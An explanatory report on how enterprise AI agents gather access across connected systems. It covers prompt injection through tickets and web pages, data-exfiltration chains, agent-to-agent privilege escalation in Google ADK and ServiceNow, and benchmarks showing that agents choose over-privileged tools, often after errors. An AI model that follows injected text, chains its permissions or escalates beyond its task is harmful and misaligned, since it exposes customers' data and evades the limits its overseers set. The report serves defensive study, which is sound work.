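# How AI agents accumulate access across enterprise systems, and how to limit their connections without stopping approved work

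## What an enterprise agent is connected to and whose permissions it uses

An AI agent is a language model running in a software loop. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which chooses the next action. The agent acts through tools, which are functions that read, change or send something in another system. Companies give agents tools for tasks such as searching a mailbox, looking up a customer or editing a file. A connector is the software link that provides one system's tools to the agent. Most connected systems require a credential, which is a key or token they accept as proof of permission.

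A company usually has a sensible reason for each permission it grants an agent. But even when the agent's access to each system looks modest, its combined access can let it, or an outsider who manipulates it, reach data and cause effects that nobody approved. Disconnecting the agent from every system would remove this risk but also stop its approved work, so any useful limit has to start from what the agent can access and whose permission it uses at each step.

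Many connectors now follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for how agents discover and call tools. An MCP server is a program that offers the tools of one service. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, counted 177,436 tools on public MCP servers created between November 2024 and February 2026. Over that period, tools that change something, rather than only read or analyse, rose from 27% to 65% of use. Stein estimated use from downloads, which do not show whether anyone called the tool, and the count leaves out connectors that companies build for themselves. Software development accounts for two thirds of the tools and 90% of the downloads, so the figures describe programmers' agents better than agents used in sales or support.

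### A support agent and its five connections

Suppose an online retailer has a customer-support agent. Its sanctioned task, the work the retailer has approved it to do, is to answer tickets. The retailer has given it five connections for this task.

| Connection | May read | May change | May send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket inbox | Customers' messages and attachments | Status and labels of a ticket | Replies to customers |
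| Customer records | Names, addresses, orders, payment history | Contact details, account notes | Nothing |
| Document store | Manuals, refund rules, any other file open to support staff | Drafts and saved answers | Nothing |
| Team chat | Channels open to the support team | Its own earlier messages | Messages to colleagues |
| Web | Public pages, such as a courier's tracking page | Nothing | Whatever text it puts into the address it requests |

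The last cell is easy to overlook. The agent fetches a page by sending a request to someone else's server, and that request can carry text out of the company. The inbox and the web also bring in untrusted content, which is text from outside the organisation's control. Otherwise, a human support worker would hold much the same permissions.

### The path of one request

Suppose a support desk employee opens a ticket about a parcel that never arrived and tells the agent to answer it. The employee has signed in to the application that runs the agent, which is called the host in the Model Context Protocol (MCP). According to MCP's *Architecture* (2026), the host opens the connections, enforces security policy, obtains the user's consent and gathers what each system returns. The first check happens at the host, which can establish who has signed in and which connectors that person or an administrator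 has switched on.

The host then sends the model the employee's request and descriptions of the available tools. The model returns a structured call with the name of a tool (here a customer lookup) and its arguments (here an order number). The model contains no permission check. Training and instructions can make an improper call unlikely, but they cannot rule it out. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that if a probabilistic guard correctly denies access 99% of the time, an attacker can target the remaining 1%.

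At this stage the call is still only text, and the host can refuse it, let it through or ask the employee. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that permission should be decided at this point, because the requester's identity, the purpose and the concrete action are all present at once. But a company can also configure a host to allow every call once the connector is on.

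If the call goes ahead, the host passes it to a client, a component that talks to only one server. Under Model Context Protocol (MCP)'s *Authorization* (2026), the client attaches an access token to every web request, and the server must verify that the token is meant for that server. A separate authorization server issues these tokens, asking the user to agree where necessary. The standard leaves two gaps. Authorization is optional in MCP, and a server that runs on the same machine as the agent should instead take its credentials from its environment, which in practice means using whatever key somebody has stored there.

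The MCP server connects to the customer database. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the server from forwarding the token it received and requires a separate token for the database. The database makes the last check by confirming that the identity on the token has the right to read the record. Microsoft says that in Foundry, its service for building and running agents, the target system validates the token and looks up the agent's roles before granting access. In security guidance from July 2026, Microsoft urges every target system to repeat the check on every call. An integration that assumes an earlier system has already checked becomes the least secure part of the chain.

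The order record then returns to the model's context. The model requests the courier's page, drafts a reply and sends it, and each step follows a similar path. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) lists the parties that one deployment may involve: a user, a host, clients, servers, authorization servers and the systems behind them, sometimes spread over several organisations. Only the host has the whole conversation. Model Context Protocol prevents servers from reading it or seeing into one another, with good reason, since the firm that runs the ticket inbox has no need to see the payment history. As a result, the customer database has to check each lookup in isolation. It can't distinguish a lookup the employee wanted from one prompted by a stranger's message, because both arrive with the same token.

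### Borrowed permissions and an identity of its own

Every token represents an identity, and a company can have an agent use either an employee's permissions or its own. To use an employee's permissions, the agent needs the employee to sign in. The application then passes the employee's token to the service that runs the agent, and the service exchanges it for one that carries both the agent's identity and the employee's delegated permissions. The agent can access only what the employee is allowed to access and has consented to share. Microsoft gives customer-support assistants as a common example. An agent that works in the background needs its own identity because no human takes part. An administrator assigns roles to that identity, as with any other account. A support agent might use employees' permissions while the desk is staffed and its own identity to process the queue at night.

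An agent that borrows a user's permissions can open only what that user can, so its access depends on who runs it. When a trainee runs the support agent, it can open manuals and refund rules in the document store. When the head of support runs it on the same ticket, it may also be able to open staff reviews and supplier contracts, which are not required for the ticket, unless the consent given to the agent covers less than the head's own access.

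An agent with its own identity has the same access no matter who is using it. This makes the agent easier to describe, audit and switch off, but it also means that an employee who isn't allowed to see payment histories can ask for them from an agent that is. The risk grows when agents share an identity. In Foundry, all the unpublished agents in a project do so by default, so a role that one of them needed is available to the rest. Microsoft warns that this allows wider damage and recommends publishing an agent that needs tighter control, which gives it a separate identity. The new identity starts without the old one's roles, so, as often happens when access is tightened, the agent's legitimate calls fail until an administrator assigns those roles again.

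Many companies end up with a mixture of agent and user identities and no record of it. Microsoft describes how teams often cannot say whether an agent acts under its own identity, a user's or both. After an incident, the logs may show which tool ran but not who authorised it. Central administration can also give an employee's agent connections that the employee never chose. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes a feature that lets administrators authorise a connector once, after which employees inherit access through their existing groups and are already connected when they first log in. This saves employees the setup, but the company may have designed those groups with only people in mind.

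### Why a fixed program is easier to permission

The usual standard for these connections and permissions is least privilege. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) states that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. The paper argues that this limits the damage from an accident, reduces interference between privileged programs, and leaves fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege. In its airline example, a reservation clerk can book and cancel seats for passengers whose names the clerk supplies, but doesn't need to print the full passenger list, which the boarding staff do need.

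Applying the principle requires someone to state the job in advance, which is feasible for conventional software. A parcel-tracking program, for example, takes an order number, runs one query and fills in a template. Its developer can ask for read access to one column of one table, and a reviewer can read the code to confirm that it needs nothing else. Christodorescu and colleagues make the same point about phone apps, whose developers choose permissions from a list and show them to the user at installation.

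An agent has no such program to inspect, because it works out its steps as it goes from a task given in ordinary language. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent told to post a comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, saying that the work is done. Under least privilege, the agent could open that issue and write in its comment box, but could access nothing else on the site. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs permission to read it and no longer needs permission to write. The software that sets permissions could safely clear the agent's context and work them out again, but the agent would lose what it had learned. If the software keeps the context, it must revise the permissions while the context contains untrusted text.

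The access the support agent needs varies by ticket. A late parcel requires one order record, a billing dispute requires a payment history, and a faulty product may require a technical document and a question to a colleague. An administrator who has to set permissions before any ticket arrives will grant everything these tickets might need, and the agent then has all that access on every ticket. These permissions can satisfy least privilege for the agent's job as a whole and still be far too broad for a given ticket. They also tend to grow. Microsoft describes teams that give an agent a broad reading role, later want it to fix the problems it finds, and add more write access than they intended without revisiting the original design.

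Human support workers have the same combined permissions, and companies manage, even though people also fall for fraudulent messages. An agent differs in how it treats the text it reads, and the older literature on computer security describes the resulting failure well.

### Confused deputies, ambient authority and prompt injection

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The operators had given the compiler permission to write to its own directory so that it could keep statistics there, but the directory also held the company's billing file. One user learned the billing file's name and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler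 had permission for that directory, and the billing information was lost.

No single part had malfunctioned. The compiler had authority from both its caller and its own licence, and it had no way to specify which to use. Hardy called it a confused deputy. His account of the attempted repairs is directly relevant to agents. Each new clause that allowed a class of files made some previously secure programs insecure, and each new restriction broke legitimate programs. The rule for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "ands" and "ors". Hardy preferred to use capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the permission to use it. A caller who may not write to the billing file has no such reference to give the compiler.

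The support agent is a deputy of this sort whenever it runs under its own identity. Suppose a colleague from marketing asks it in team chat for a customer's payment history. The colleague isn't allowed to access that record, but the agent is, and the request reaches the customer database under the agent's identity alone.

Ambient authority makes such confusion easy. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines it as authority that its user exercises without selecting it. On the Unix operating system, for example, a program names the file it wants without presenting a credential, and the request succeeds or fails depending on who is running the program. An agent's tools usually work the same way from the model's side. The model names a customer, the surrounding software attaches the token, and the tool returns the record. The call need not specify which ticket the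 record is for or who requested it. Under a strict capability design, opening a ticket would give the agent a reference to that one customer's record, and it could not request any other. But the agent then couldn't help a customer who writes in about an order placed from a spouse's account.

Prompt injection lets outsiders use an agent's permissions by hiding instructions in untrusted content, which the agent follows as if its user had given them. For example, a support ticket might contain an ordinary complaint followed by an instruction to look up a different customer and include the address in the reply. The sender needs no account at the company and no stolen credential, because the agent uses a valid token to look up a record it is allowed to read, then sends the answer through a tool it is allowed to use. Surapani and colleagues therefore class prompt injection as a way around authorization,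 since the agent treats text from a tool's output as if it had the authority of the human it acts for. They treat an inbox as both a system to protect and a source of hostile instructions. How much such a message can achieve depends on what else the agent can read and where it can send information.

Forbidding agents to act on anything they read would stop the attack, but it would also stop much of the work. Tool descriptions are instructions from outside, and an agent summarising one GitLab issue may rightly go on to a second issue that the first depends on. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish a helpful adjustment from an injection by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task. A browser can usually tell which site supplied a script and confine the script accordingly. But an agent's context mixes the employee's request, the customer's complaint and the courier's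 page into one stretch of text, so the source of an instruction is hard to establish.

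## How separate permissions combine into a chain

The harm an injected instruction can cause depends on the agent's effective access, which is everything the agent can read or cause, directly or through other systems and agents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes a permission, which allows one specific operation, from authority, which covers all the resources someone may reach and all the effects they may produce. In the paper's example, an assistant writing a report from approved records can process them itself or pass them to a hosted service. The user gets the report either way, but the hosted service also gets the records, and permission to read a document doesn't include permission to pass it on. The agent chooses between these options while it works, so whoever granted the access may never have considered whether it should share the records.

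An access chain is a sequence of individually permitted steps whose combined result nobody approved. According to *AGATE* (2026), which proposes a defence against such chains, the order of the steps, their arguments and their authorization determine whether a combination crosses a protected boundary. A chain can form without an attacker. For example, the retailer's support agent might find a supplier's contract in the document store, decide that one clause answers a customer's question, and quote it in the reply.

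### The lethal trifecta

In that example the agent joined private data to an outbound channel, meaning any tool or network route that can carry information out of the organisation. It needed both connections, because the document store can't send anything and the reply tool can't open a contract. The agent's context links the two, because the model can put anything it has read there into anything it writes.

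An outsider can exploit an agent's combined permissions if the agent also reads untrusted content. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three capabilities that together make this possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can plant an instruction in the content that gets an agent with all three to fetch the private data and send it out.

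The support agent's five connections supply each of these more than once. The web connection alone supplies two of the three, even if an administrator has listed it as read-only. This is because Willison counts a tool as a way to communicate externally if it can request a web page, load an image or show the user a link to click.

Removing any one capability breaks this chain, but the trifecta describes only data theft. An agent with no outbound channel could still follow a hostile instruction to delete a ticket or change an account. A later guideline, the Rule of Two, covers such changes as well as outbound messages.

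The trifecta comes from the combination of tools an agent holds, so it can't be detected by checking one call at a time. When a hostile ticket gets the support agent to reply with another customer's address, the lookup passes as a valid request, and the reply looks routine because customers sometimes ask the retailer to confirm a delivery address. The reply is improper because the address belongs to someone else, which only the earlier steps show. *STAC* (2025) demonstrates attacks of this type, in which every tool call passes a safety check but the sequence is harmful.

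The exposure begins when an administrator switches on the connector that supplies the missing capability, even before the agent makes any call. It lasts for the session, which is as long as the agent keeps the same working context. Clearing the context between tickets would separate one customer's data from the next customer's message, but the agent could still read anything it had saved to the document store.

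Companies tend to review access one connection at a time, which is a poor way to find such combinations. An article that the security vendor Reco contributed to The Hacker News describes a finance employee who gives a meeting summariser access to a mailbox, a productivity assistant access to a shared drive, and a third tool access to the customer database. Each application's owner sees one reasonable grant, and each audit log covers one side of the connection. Most existing defences for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) also protect individual tools, according to *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026), which found persistent gaps at the host, where the tools come together. Willison writes that vendors usually respond to a reported attack by closing the outbound channel in their own product, but they can't do this for a combination that a customer has assembled from several suppliers.

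An agent can derive a private fact by combining pieces of information that are harmless on their own. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) calls this "privacy inversion". For instance, a delivery address and a remark in a ticket about holiday dates together show when a house will be empty. A rule that protects only records marked as sensitive would not prevent this.

### Counting the chains

The number of possible chains grows quickly as an agent gains tools. Suppose a larger version of the support agent has 12 relevant tools. Five read outside content, four read private data, and three send information outward: one replies to customers, one messages couriers and one sends surveys. An attacker needs one tool of each kind, so there are 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 possible three-step chains. If the retailer removes the courier and survey tools, 5 × 4 × 1 = 20 remain.

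| Change to the 12 tools | Read outside content | Read private data | Send outward | Three-step chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 4 | 3 | 60 |
| Remove two outbound tools | 5 | 4 | 1 | 20 |
| Remove two private-data tools | 5 | 2 | 3 | 30 |
| Remove two outside-content tools | 3 | 4 | 3 | 36 |
| Add a connector with one tool of each kind | 6 | 5 | 4 | 120 |

Removing a tool from the smallest group eliminates the most chains. An extra connector can add more chains than expected. In the last row, three new tools double the total. Removing tools also creates work that the table doesn't show, since an employee now has to message the couriers and someone else has to send the surveys.

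An attacker needs only one working chain, so an agent with 20 chains isn't necessarily three times as safe as one with 60. The more practical benefit is that the 20 remaining chains all end at the reply tool, so a single check there could cover them. This assumes each tool has only one role. If one of the five outside-content tools fetches web pages, it can also send text out in its requests, which makes it a fourth outbound tool. The original total is then 5 × 4 × 4 = 80, and removing the same two outbound tools leaves 40, half of which bypass the check on replies. Longer chains, and chains that pass through other systems, require a graph model.

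### A census of public tools

In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) measured how many public MCP tools can bring in outside text, read private data or send text to an external destination. They collected 1,360 servers offering 12,230 tools from two hosting sites and one open-source list, including only servers they could run directly from a standard package. They used a language model to classify each tool from its description, and three reviewers checked the results. This stage flagged 5,666 tools.

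The researchers then tested whether the flagged tools worked. They automated Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, to call each tool by name, using planted text and fake secrets where possible. A language model and the three reviewers examined the logs and confirmed at least one usable capability in 1,062 tools (8.7% of the total) on 370 servers (27.2%). The census probably undercounts the tools with such capabilities on these servers, because a tool had to run successfully to qualify.

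Among the confirmed tools, 487 could bring in outside text, 406 could read private data and 190 could send information out. Only 19 had more than one of these capabilities, and only two had all three, one of them because it runs arbitrary commands on the computer. A company that inspected tools individually and rejected only those with all three capabilities would reject two and accept the other 1,060. The capabilities also tend to come from different kinds of product. Communication and email servers were the most likely to offer a sending tool (37%), while development and testing servers were the most likely to offer access to private data (29%). A company that connects both kinds for good reasons can end up with two of the three capabilities.

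Zhao and colleagues assembled ten chains from popular tools to test whether the pieces would work together. For nine chains they paired tools at random across servers, and for the tenth they used all three tools from one Microsoft 365 server. They tested each chain ten times by asking Cursor to fetch a page or message that contained a hostile instruction. Nine of the ten chains sent private data to the researchers' destination at least once, which is a generous criterion for success. The attack succeeded in 36 of all 100 trials, and individual chains succeeded between zero and eight times out of ten. The chain that always failed joined a web scraper, a work-planning board and a catalogue of music collections. Zhao and colleagues concluded that a model is easier to lead from one tool to the next when the tools have related functions, as in a support agent whose tools all serve one job.

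They then ran one chain, which fetched a page, read a file and sent an email, with seven model settings in five applications. It worked at least once with five of the seven, but never with GPT-5 or Claude 4.5 Sonnet. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash sent out the data in most trials.

The headline numbers are weaker evidence about current enterprise deployments than they seem. Zhao and colleagues ran the tests on a MacBook in a home and set the software to carry out tool calls without asking. A company may require approvals, restrict outgoing network traffic or limit which connectors employees can install, and any of these could break a chain. Some users do work without approvals, though, and the usage statistics the researchers cite show full automatic approval among about 20% of new users and over 40% of experienced ones. About 30% of the servers needed tokens that the researchers found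 hard to get, for example because they required enterprise authentication, so the tests covered business systems least well. The census also left out companies' private connectors.

The models tested are also older than the ones companies now use. The two that resisted every attempt were among the newest in the test. Having no successes in 75 attempts on each would usually put the true success rate below about 4%, but only for three fixed wordings of one attack on one chain. A real attacker can keep rewriting the attack. The success rates therefore can't show whether current agents are vulnerable or safe. The count of capabilities is still informative because it doesn't depend on which model the agent uses.

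### Credentials that open another system

The census assumes that the agent already holds every tool in the chain, but a credential can give it access to systems that aren't in its list of connectors. Suppose a colleague pasted a key for the warehouse system into a setup guide in the document store. The support agent has permission to read the guide, and the model can read the key like any other text. If the agent has a general tool for making web requests or running commands, it may be able to use the key to open the warehouse system. Without such a tool, it can still send the key to someone who will use it.

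Tools described as having a narrow purpose may also be able to reach stored keys. An MCP server on an employee's computer normally runs with all of that employee's file permissions, and approving a tool call does not limit what the server can reach. *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines cases in which hostile text could direct a tool to a file outside its apparent purpose. In Anthropic's Git server, a tool for adding files to a code repository accepted a file from elsewhere on the computer, and a second tool, which displays pending changes, then returned the file's contents, though both calls looked like routine work on the repository.

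The researchers catalogued 21,097 servers and examined 4,806 of them more closely. Of these, 787 (16.4%) could access files although their category didn't suggest it. That is only a coarse warning sign, because a note-taking server, for example, has good reason to save files. Stronger evidence comes from 150 instances in which a tool disclosed a planted secret when it ran without confinement, but didn't disclose it in a sandbox that limited its file access, where it still completed a legitimate operation. The tests began at the tool call, so they don't show how often an agent would make such a call.

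Sometimes an agent or script doesn't need to find a credential because a server already uses one for any caller. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, analysed 6,137 MCP servers and found that in 2,846 (46.4%) authorization was missing, cached or reused between calls. If the head of support signs in to such a server once, another agent or script that can reach it may be able to use the same approval.

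### Text that triggers another agent

An agent may be able to cause an effect that it has no tool or key to produce directly. For example, the support agent can change a ticket's labels. If the finance department has an automation that pays a refund whenever a ticket is labeled "refund approved", the agent can trigger refunds by adding that label. The ticket system's administrator considers the label harmless, and the finance department expects only staff to apply it.

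In *I'll Just Call You*, Lisichkin (2026) found this structure in the public code repository for Google's Agent Development Kit, which developers use to build agents. One agent sorted incoming contributions and could comment on them. More powerful agents started work when a trusted project member left a certain kind of comment. The sorting agent posted from a trusted account, so an outsider who could influence its comments could start the powerful agents. A later automation in the same repository had long-lived credentials in its working environment, which extended the chain to other systems. Lisichkin, a researcher at Pillar Security, reproduced the handover in a test copy. The model did not follow early attempts and complied only after Lisichkin made the request resemble its normal work, which is a reason for caution about tests that use fixed wordings.

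Google decided that the first reported attack didn't qualify for a reward because a human maintainer would still have had to accept the malicious code. It still hardened the repository and, according to OECD's *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python* (2026), deleted the vulnerable workflows. Human review was a barrier, but the agents could forge approvals that a reviewer might rely on. Lisichkin argues that the public sorting agent, the restricted review agents and the limited tokens were each defensible on their own, and that the weakness was in the connections between them.

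The reader of an agent's text can also be a person. At Meta, for example, an agent posted unapproved advice on an internal forum and, The Information reported, exposed data to employees who weren't authorised to see it.

### Handing the task to an agent with wider permissions

Many companies want agents to pass work to one another, so a handover may be deliberate. The support agent might ask a billing agent to explain a charge, for example. The limits on the original request can get lost on the way. Surapani and colleagues describe a case in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains a request for a payment. The agent passes that request to a finance agent without saying that the user authorised only reading. The finance agent has a valid credential for payments, and the payment system can verify the credential but cannot check what the user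 originally allowed.

AppOmni, a security company that sells monitoring for such agents, demonstrated a handover between agents in ServiceNow, a platform for support tickets and internal requests. Under the default settings, ServiceNow's agents could find and recruit one another. In the test, a user could create tickets but couldn't read other people's. This user planted an instruction in a ticket. When an administrator later asked a ticket-sorting agent to process it, that agent recruited a record-editing agent, which copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the user's own. The agents ran with the administrator's privileges, and ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

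The data never left the company's systems in this test. An insider obtained it through a ticket, so blocking external traffic would have had no effect. AppOmni's researcher told The Hacker News (2025) that the behaviour was expected under certain default options and wasn't a bug in the AI. AppOmni recommends separating agents into teams by task and requiring a person to approve powerful actions. Separate teams would also prevent some of the useful collaboration that the platform supports by letting agents find each other.

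An agent can't be relied on to refuse a request from another agent that lacks permission for the action. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) observes that developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever sends them a prompt. It also describes how, in a system that lets agents launch other agents, an agent that lacks a permission can create a new agent that has it and delegate the action. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) demonstrates the simpler case of a request to an existing agent. In a smart home, a search agent with no control over the front door got another agent to unlock it. The search agent could be malicious from the start or compromised by a hostile search result.

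### Granting access to someone else

Some agents can't read sensitive data but can control who can. An agent that processes requests to join staff groups may have no access to payroll files, but if it adds someone to the payroll group, that person can open them. In other tests, AppOmni induced ServiceNow agents to give a user the administrator role. The new administrator can then sign in and read the data directly, without the agent.

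A permission to manage identities can also lead to wider access. Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* describes a flaw in a Microsoft role for managing the identities of AI agents. Someone with only this role could make themselves the owner of an unrelated service's identity, add a new credential to it and sign in as that service. A review of only the data the role could read would have missed this flaw, which Microsoft has since fixed.

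The support agent has a modest version of this power because it can change customers' contact details. If the retailer sends password resets to the email address on file, anyone who gets the agent to change that address can take over the account. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that attackers took over Instagram accounts in a similar way, when Meta's support assistant added new email addresses during password resets. The attack doesn't require the agent to read private data, so an agent that passes a check for the lethal trifecta may still be exposed. Removing the agent's permission to edit contact details would prevent this attack, but customers who had changed their email address would then have to wait for a human to update it.

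## How often agents take more access than a task needs

An agent can use more access than a task needs even when nobody is attacking it. Suppose a customer asks the retailer's support agent to correct a misspelt street name. The agent could do this with a tool that edits a single customer's address or with one that can run any update on the whole customer database. If it uses the address tool, it still holds excess access through the database tool. If it chooses the database tool instead, it uses more access than it needs, and a mistake in the update could alter every customer's record.

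According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), 53% of organisations have had agents exceed their intended permissions. Zenity, which sells security products for agents, commissioned the survey. The survey counts organisations that recall at least one such event, so it doesn't measure how often agents exceed their permissions on ordinary tasks.

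### Permissions that go unused

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026), which proposes lending agents extra access for short periods, cites two figures on excess permissions. In one vendor's analysis, identities used only 1% of their permissions, and in another study, 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more access than they needed. Both figures are several years old, and neither measures AI agents.

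The 1% comes from Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023), which draws on more than 500 risk assessments of accounts on the Amazon, Microsoft and Google clouds. Accounts for software, such as scripts and virtual machines, outnumbered those for people by ten to one. Idle accounts explain much of the gap between permissions granted and used, since over 60% of accounts had used none of their permissions in the previous 90 days. More than half of all accounts had every permission on every resource. The three clouds offer over 40,000 permissions, so even a busy account with that much access would use a tiny share. Microsoft sold a product for removing unused permissions, which gave it a reason to stress the problem. Its *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* (2024) gave a similar figure of 2% for 209 million identities in 2023.

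The 99.8% figure comes from *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022). GitHub is a site where developers store and manage code, and a workflow is an automated routine, such as one that tests new code when someone submits it. Each workflow received a token that could read and change the code unless its developer set other permissions, and developers set permissions for only 900 of the 447,238 workflows. The figure therefore measures how often developers left a broad default in place, not how many workflows could have managed with less access. Koishybayev and colleagues selected projects in which a workflow had already caused some recorded activity, so some of the workflows probably needed to make changes. The setting was also new, as GitHub introduced it in April 2021 and the data end that July (GitHub, 2021).

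GitHub (2023) later made read-only access the default for new organisations and projects but left existing ones as they were. A few months afterwards, GitHub (2023) acknowledged that many workflows still had full write access they didn't need. *Revisiting Security Practices for GitHub Actions Workflows* (Huang and Lin) followed 18,938 workflows and found that the share with no stated permissions fell from 84.7% in December 2022 to 74.9% in September 2024. These workflows all belong to projects that predate the read-only default, so many may still be able to change code. An optional restriction evidently does little when the default is broad, and the same is probably true of a company's agents.

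A newer study more closely matches the situation of an office agent that borrows an employee's permissions. The security vendors Cyera and Oso examined the access of 2.4 million workers over 90 days, but they describe the main result differently. Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) reports that 96 out of 100 workers took no action in most applications, and the rest used 17% of their permissions. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) reports that workers used less than 4% of the access they had. These are different quantities, so the 96% only roughly indicates that most access goes unused.

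Both vendors warn that an agent may use permissions that the employee has never used, because it won't share the habits that keep employees away from most of their access. A 90-day record of use would miss permissions that the finance team needs only at the end of the year, so Cyera is too optimistic when it says companies can revoke unused access without anyone noticing.

An agent can get much more access than it needs, even for a simple task. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa describe a coding agent that must summarise the open issues in one GitHub project, a task that needs two read-only tools. If the user connects the agent with an older, broad type of token, it gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, and it can use them on every project the user can access.

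Excess access also depends on how long an agent keeps each permission. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts the permissions that an agent could use at each step but doesn't need for that step. Suppose the support agent looks up an order, fetches the courier's page and sends a reply. If it has all three permissions throughout, two are unnecessary at each step, for a total of six. If it receives each permission when it first needs it and then keeps it, the total is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. The remaining excess is access the agent has finished with, such as the order lookup, which it can still use while writing the reply.

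These two arrangements averaged 26 and 13 across 12 workflows that Yu and colleagues constructed, compared with 117 for an agent that had every permission in the relevant area. The averages follow from the design of the workflows and don't describe real companies, but they show that an agent can hold excess access during a task even if its list of permissions matches the task exactly.

### Choosing a more powerful tool than necessary

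Idle permissions become more dangerous if agents tend to use them. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measures this tendency with a benchmark called ToolPrivBench. Each of its 544 scenarios gives an agent a task and six simulated tools, any of which could complete the task. Three are limited, and three have higher privileges, such as wider access or the ability to skip safety checks. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager, either through the usual personnel system or by writing directly to the employee database, which bypasses validation. Two language models and human reviewers checked that the limited tools were sufficient.

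The agent has up to five turns. Its first call to each limited tool returns a temporary error, such as a failed connection, but a second call to the same tool works. The main measure is the share of scenarios in which the agent uses a high-privilege tool before trying all three limited ones. Yang and colleagues also count how many limited tools the agent tried before escalating. Zero means it went straight to a high-privilege tool, and one or two means it escalated after errors.

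Six of the eleven models escalated early in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had the highest rate at 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Errors greatly increased the rate. GPT-5.2 escalated early in 53 scenarios, and 48 of those escalations followed an error, 13 after it had tried one limited tool and 35 after it had tried two. In the other 5, it went straight to a high-privilege tool.

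Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues reran the benchmark in October 2026 and directly tested how errors affected three small models (*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, 2026). Qwen3-8B used a high-privilege tool in 8.1% of scenarios when every tool worked, but escalated early in 56.6% when first calls failed. A larger Qwen model showed the same pattern, but Llama-3.1-8B did not. Companies want agents to work around errors, but a dropped connection doesn't show that a task needs more privilege. A brief fault in the retailer's address tool could lead its agent to update the database directly.

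The rerun also shows that the main measure misses many escalations. It doesn't count cases where an agent tries each limited tool once and then uses a high-privilege one, even though a retry would have worked. Kimi K2.5 escalated early in 18.0% of scenarios but used a high-privilege tool at some point in 87.3%. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 5.7% and 16.0%.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had low rates on both counts (1.5% and 7.9%), but it completed only 19.9% of the tasks. It usually tried each limited tool once, then stopped and reported the failure, which is safe but leaves the work for someone else. Results for a single model can also vary with how researchers run it. Llama-3.1-8B escalated early in 55.9% of scenarios in the original study and 12.9% in the rerun.

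Ordinary safety training doesn't reliably stop agents from taking more access than they need. Yang and colleagues tested two small models that had received extra training to refuse harmful requests. One model's score on a separate test of harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of early escalation rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. The other model also became much less harmful, but its escalation rate fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. Refusing a harmful request is a different skill from choosing the narrower of two legitimate tools. Training aimed at that choice worked better, cutting Qwen3-8B's escalation rate from 64.9% to 27.0% with little loss on general tests.

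### Vague requests and written limits

In ToolPrivBench, the choice is fairly easy to see because a tool's description may state that it bypasses validation. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on less obvious choices involving email, online shopping and files. Its skills are written guides to a type of job that also set out what the agent may do. In the skill test, a model picks one of 20 skills for each of 600 requests. In the tool test, it receives a skill and its full guide, then selects from 56 or 62 tools for each of 1,543 requests. Li and colleagues ranked the skills and tools on five levels of privilege but didn't show the models the ranking. They also made the broader tools more convenient to use by designing them to require fewer details.

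The models failed on 35.5% to 52.7% of requests in the skill test and 45.2% to 66.6% in the tool test. In the skill test, they failed in 3.3% to 16.7% of choices when the request's wording made the necessary access clear, but in 75.3% to 87.3% when it hinted at a wider scope than the task needed. In the tool test, every model failed on at least 75% of the requests for which a broader tool was more convenient.

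FORTIS, like ToolPrivBench, found that models often choose excess access without any attack, but its results are much worse for the strongest models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 escalated early in 2.6% of scenarios in the original ToolPrivBench study, while FORTIS classed 56.0% of its tool selections as over-privileged. Part of the difference comes from FORTIS's scoring, which counts a tool selection as over-privileged if it includes anything outside the smallest suitable set, even an extra tool with low privileges. The models also only named the tools they would use and didn't run them. FORTIS's failure rates are therefore a poor guide to how often an agent would do something dangerous.

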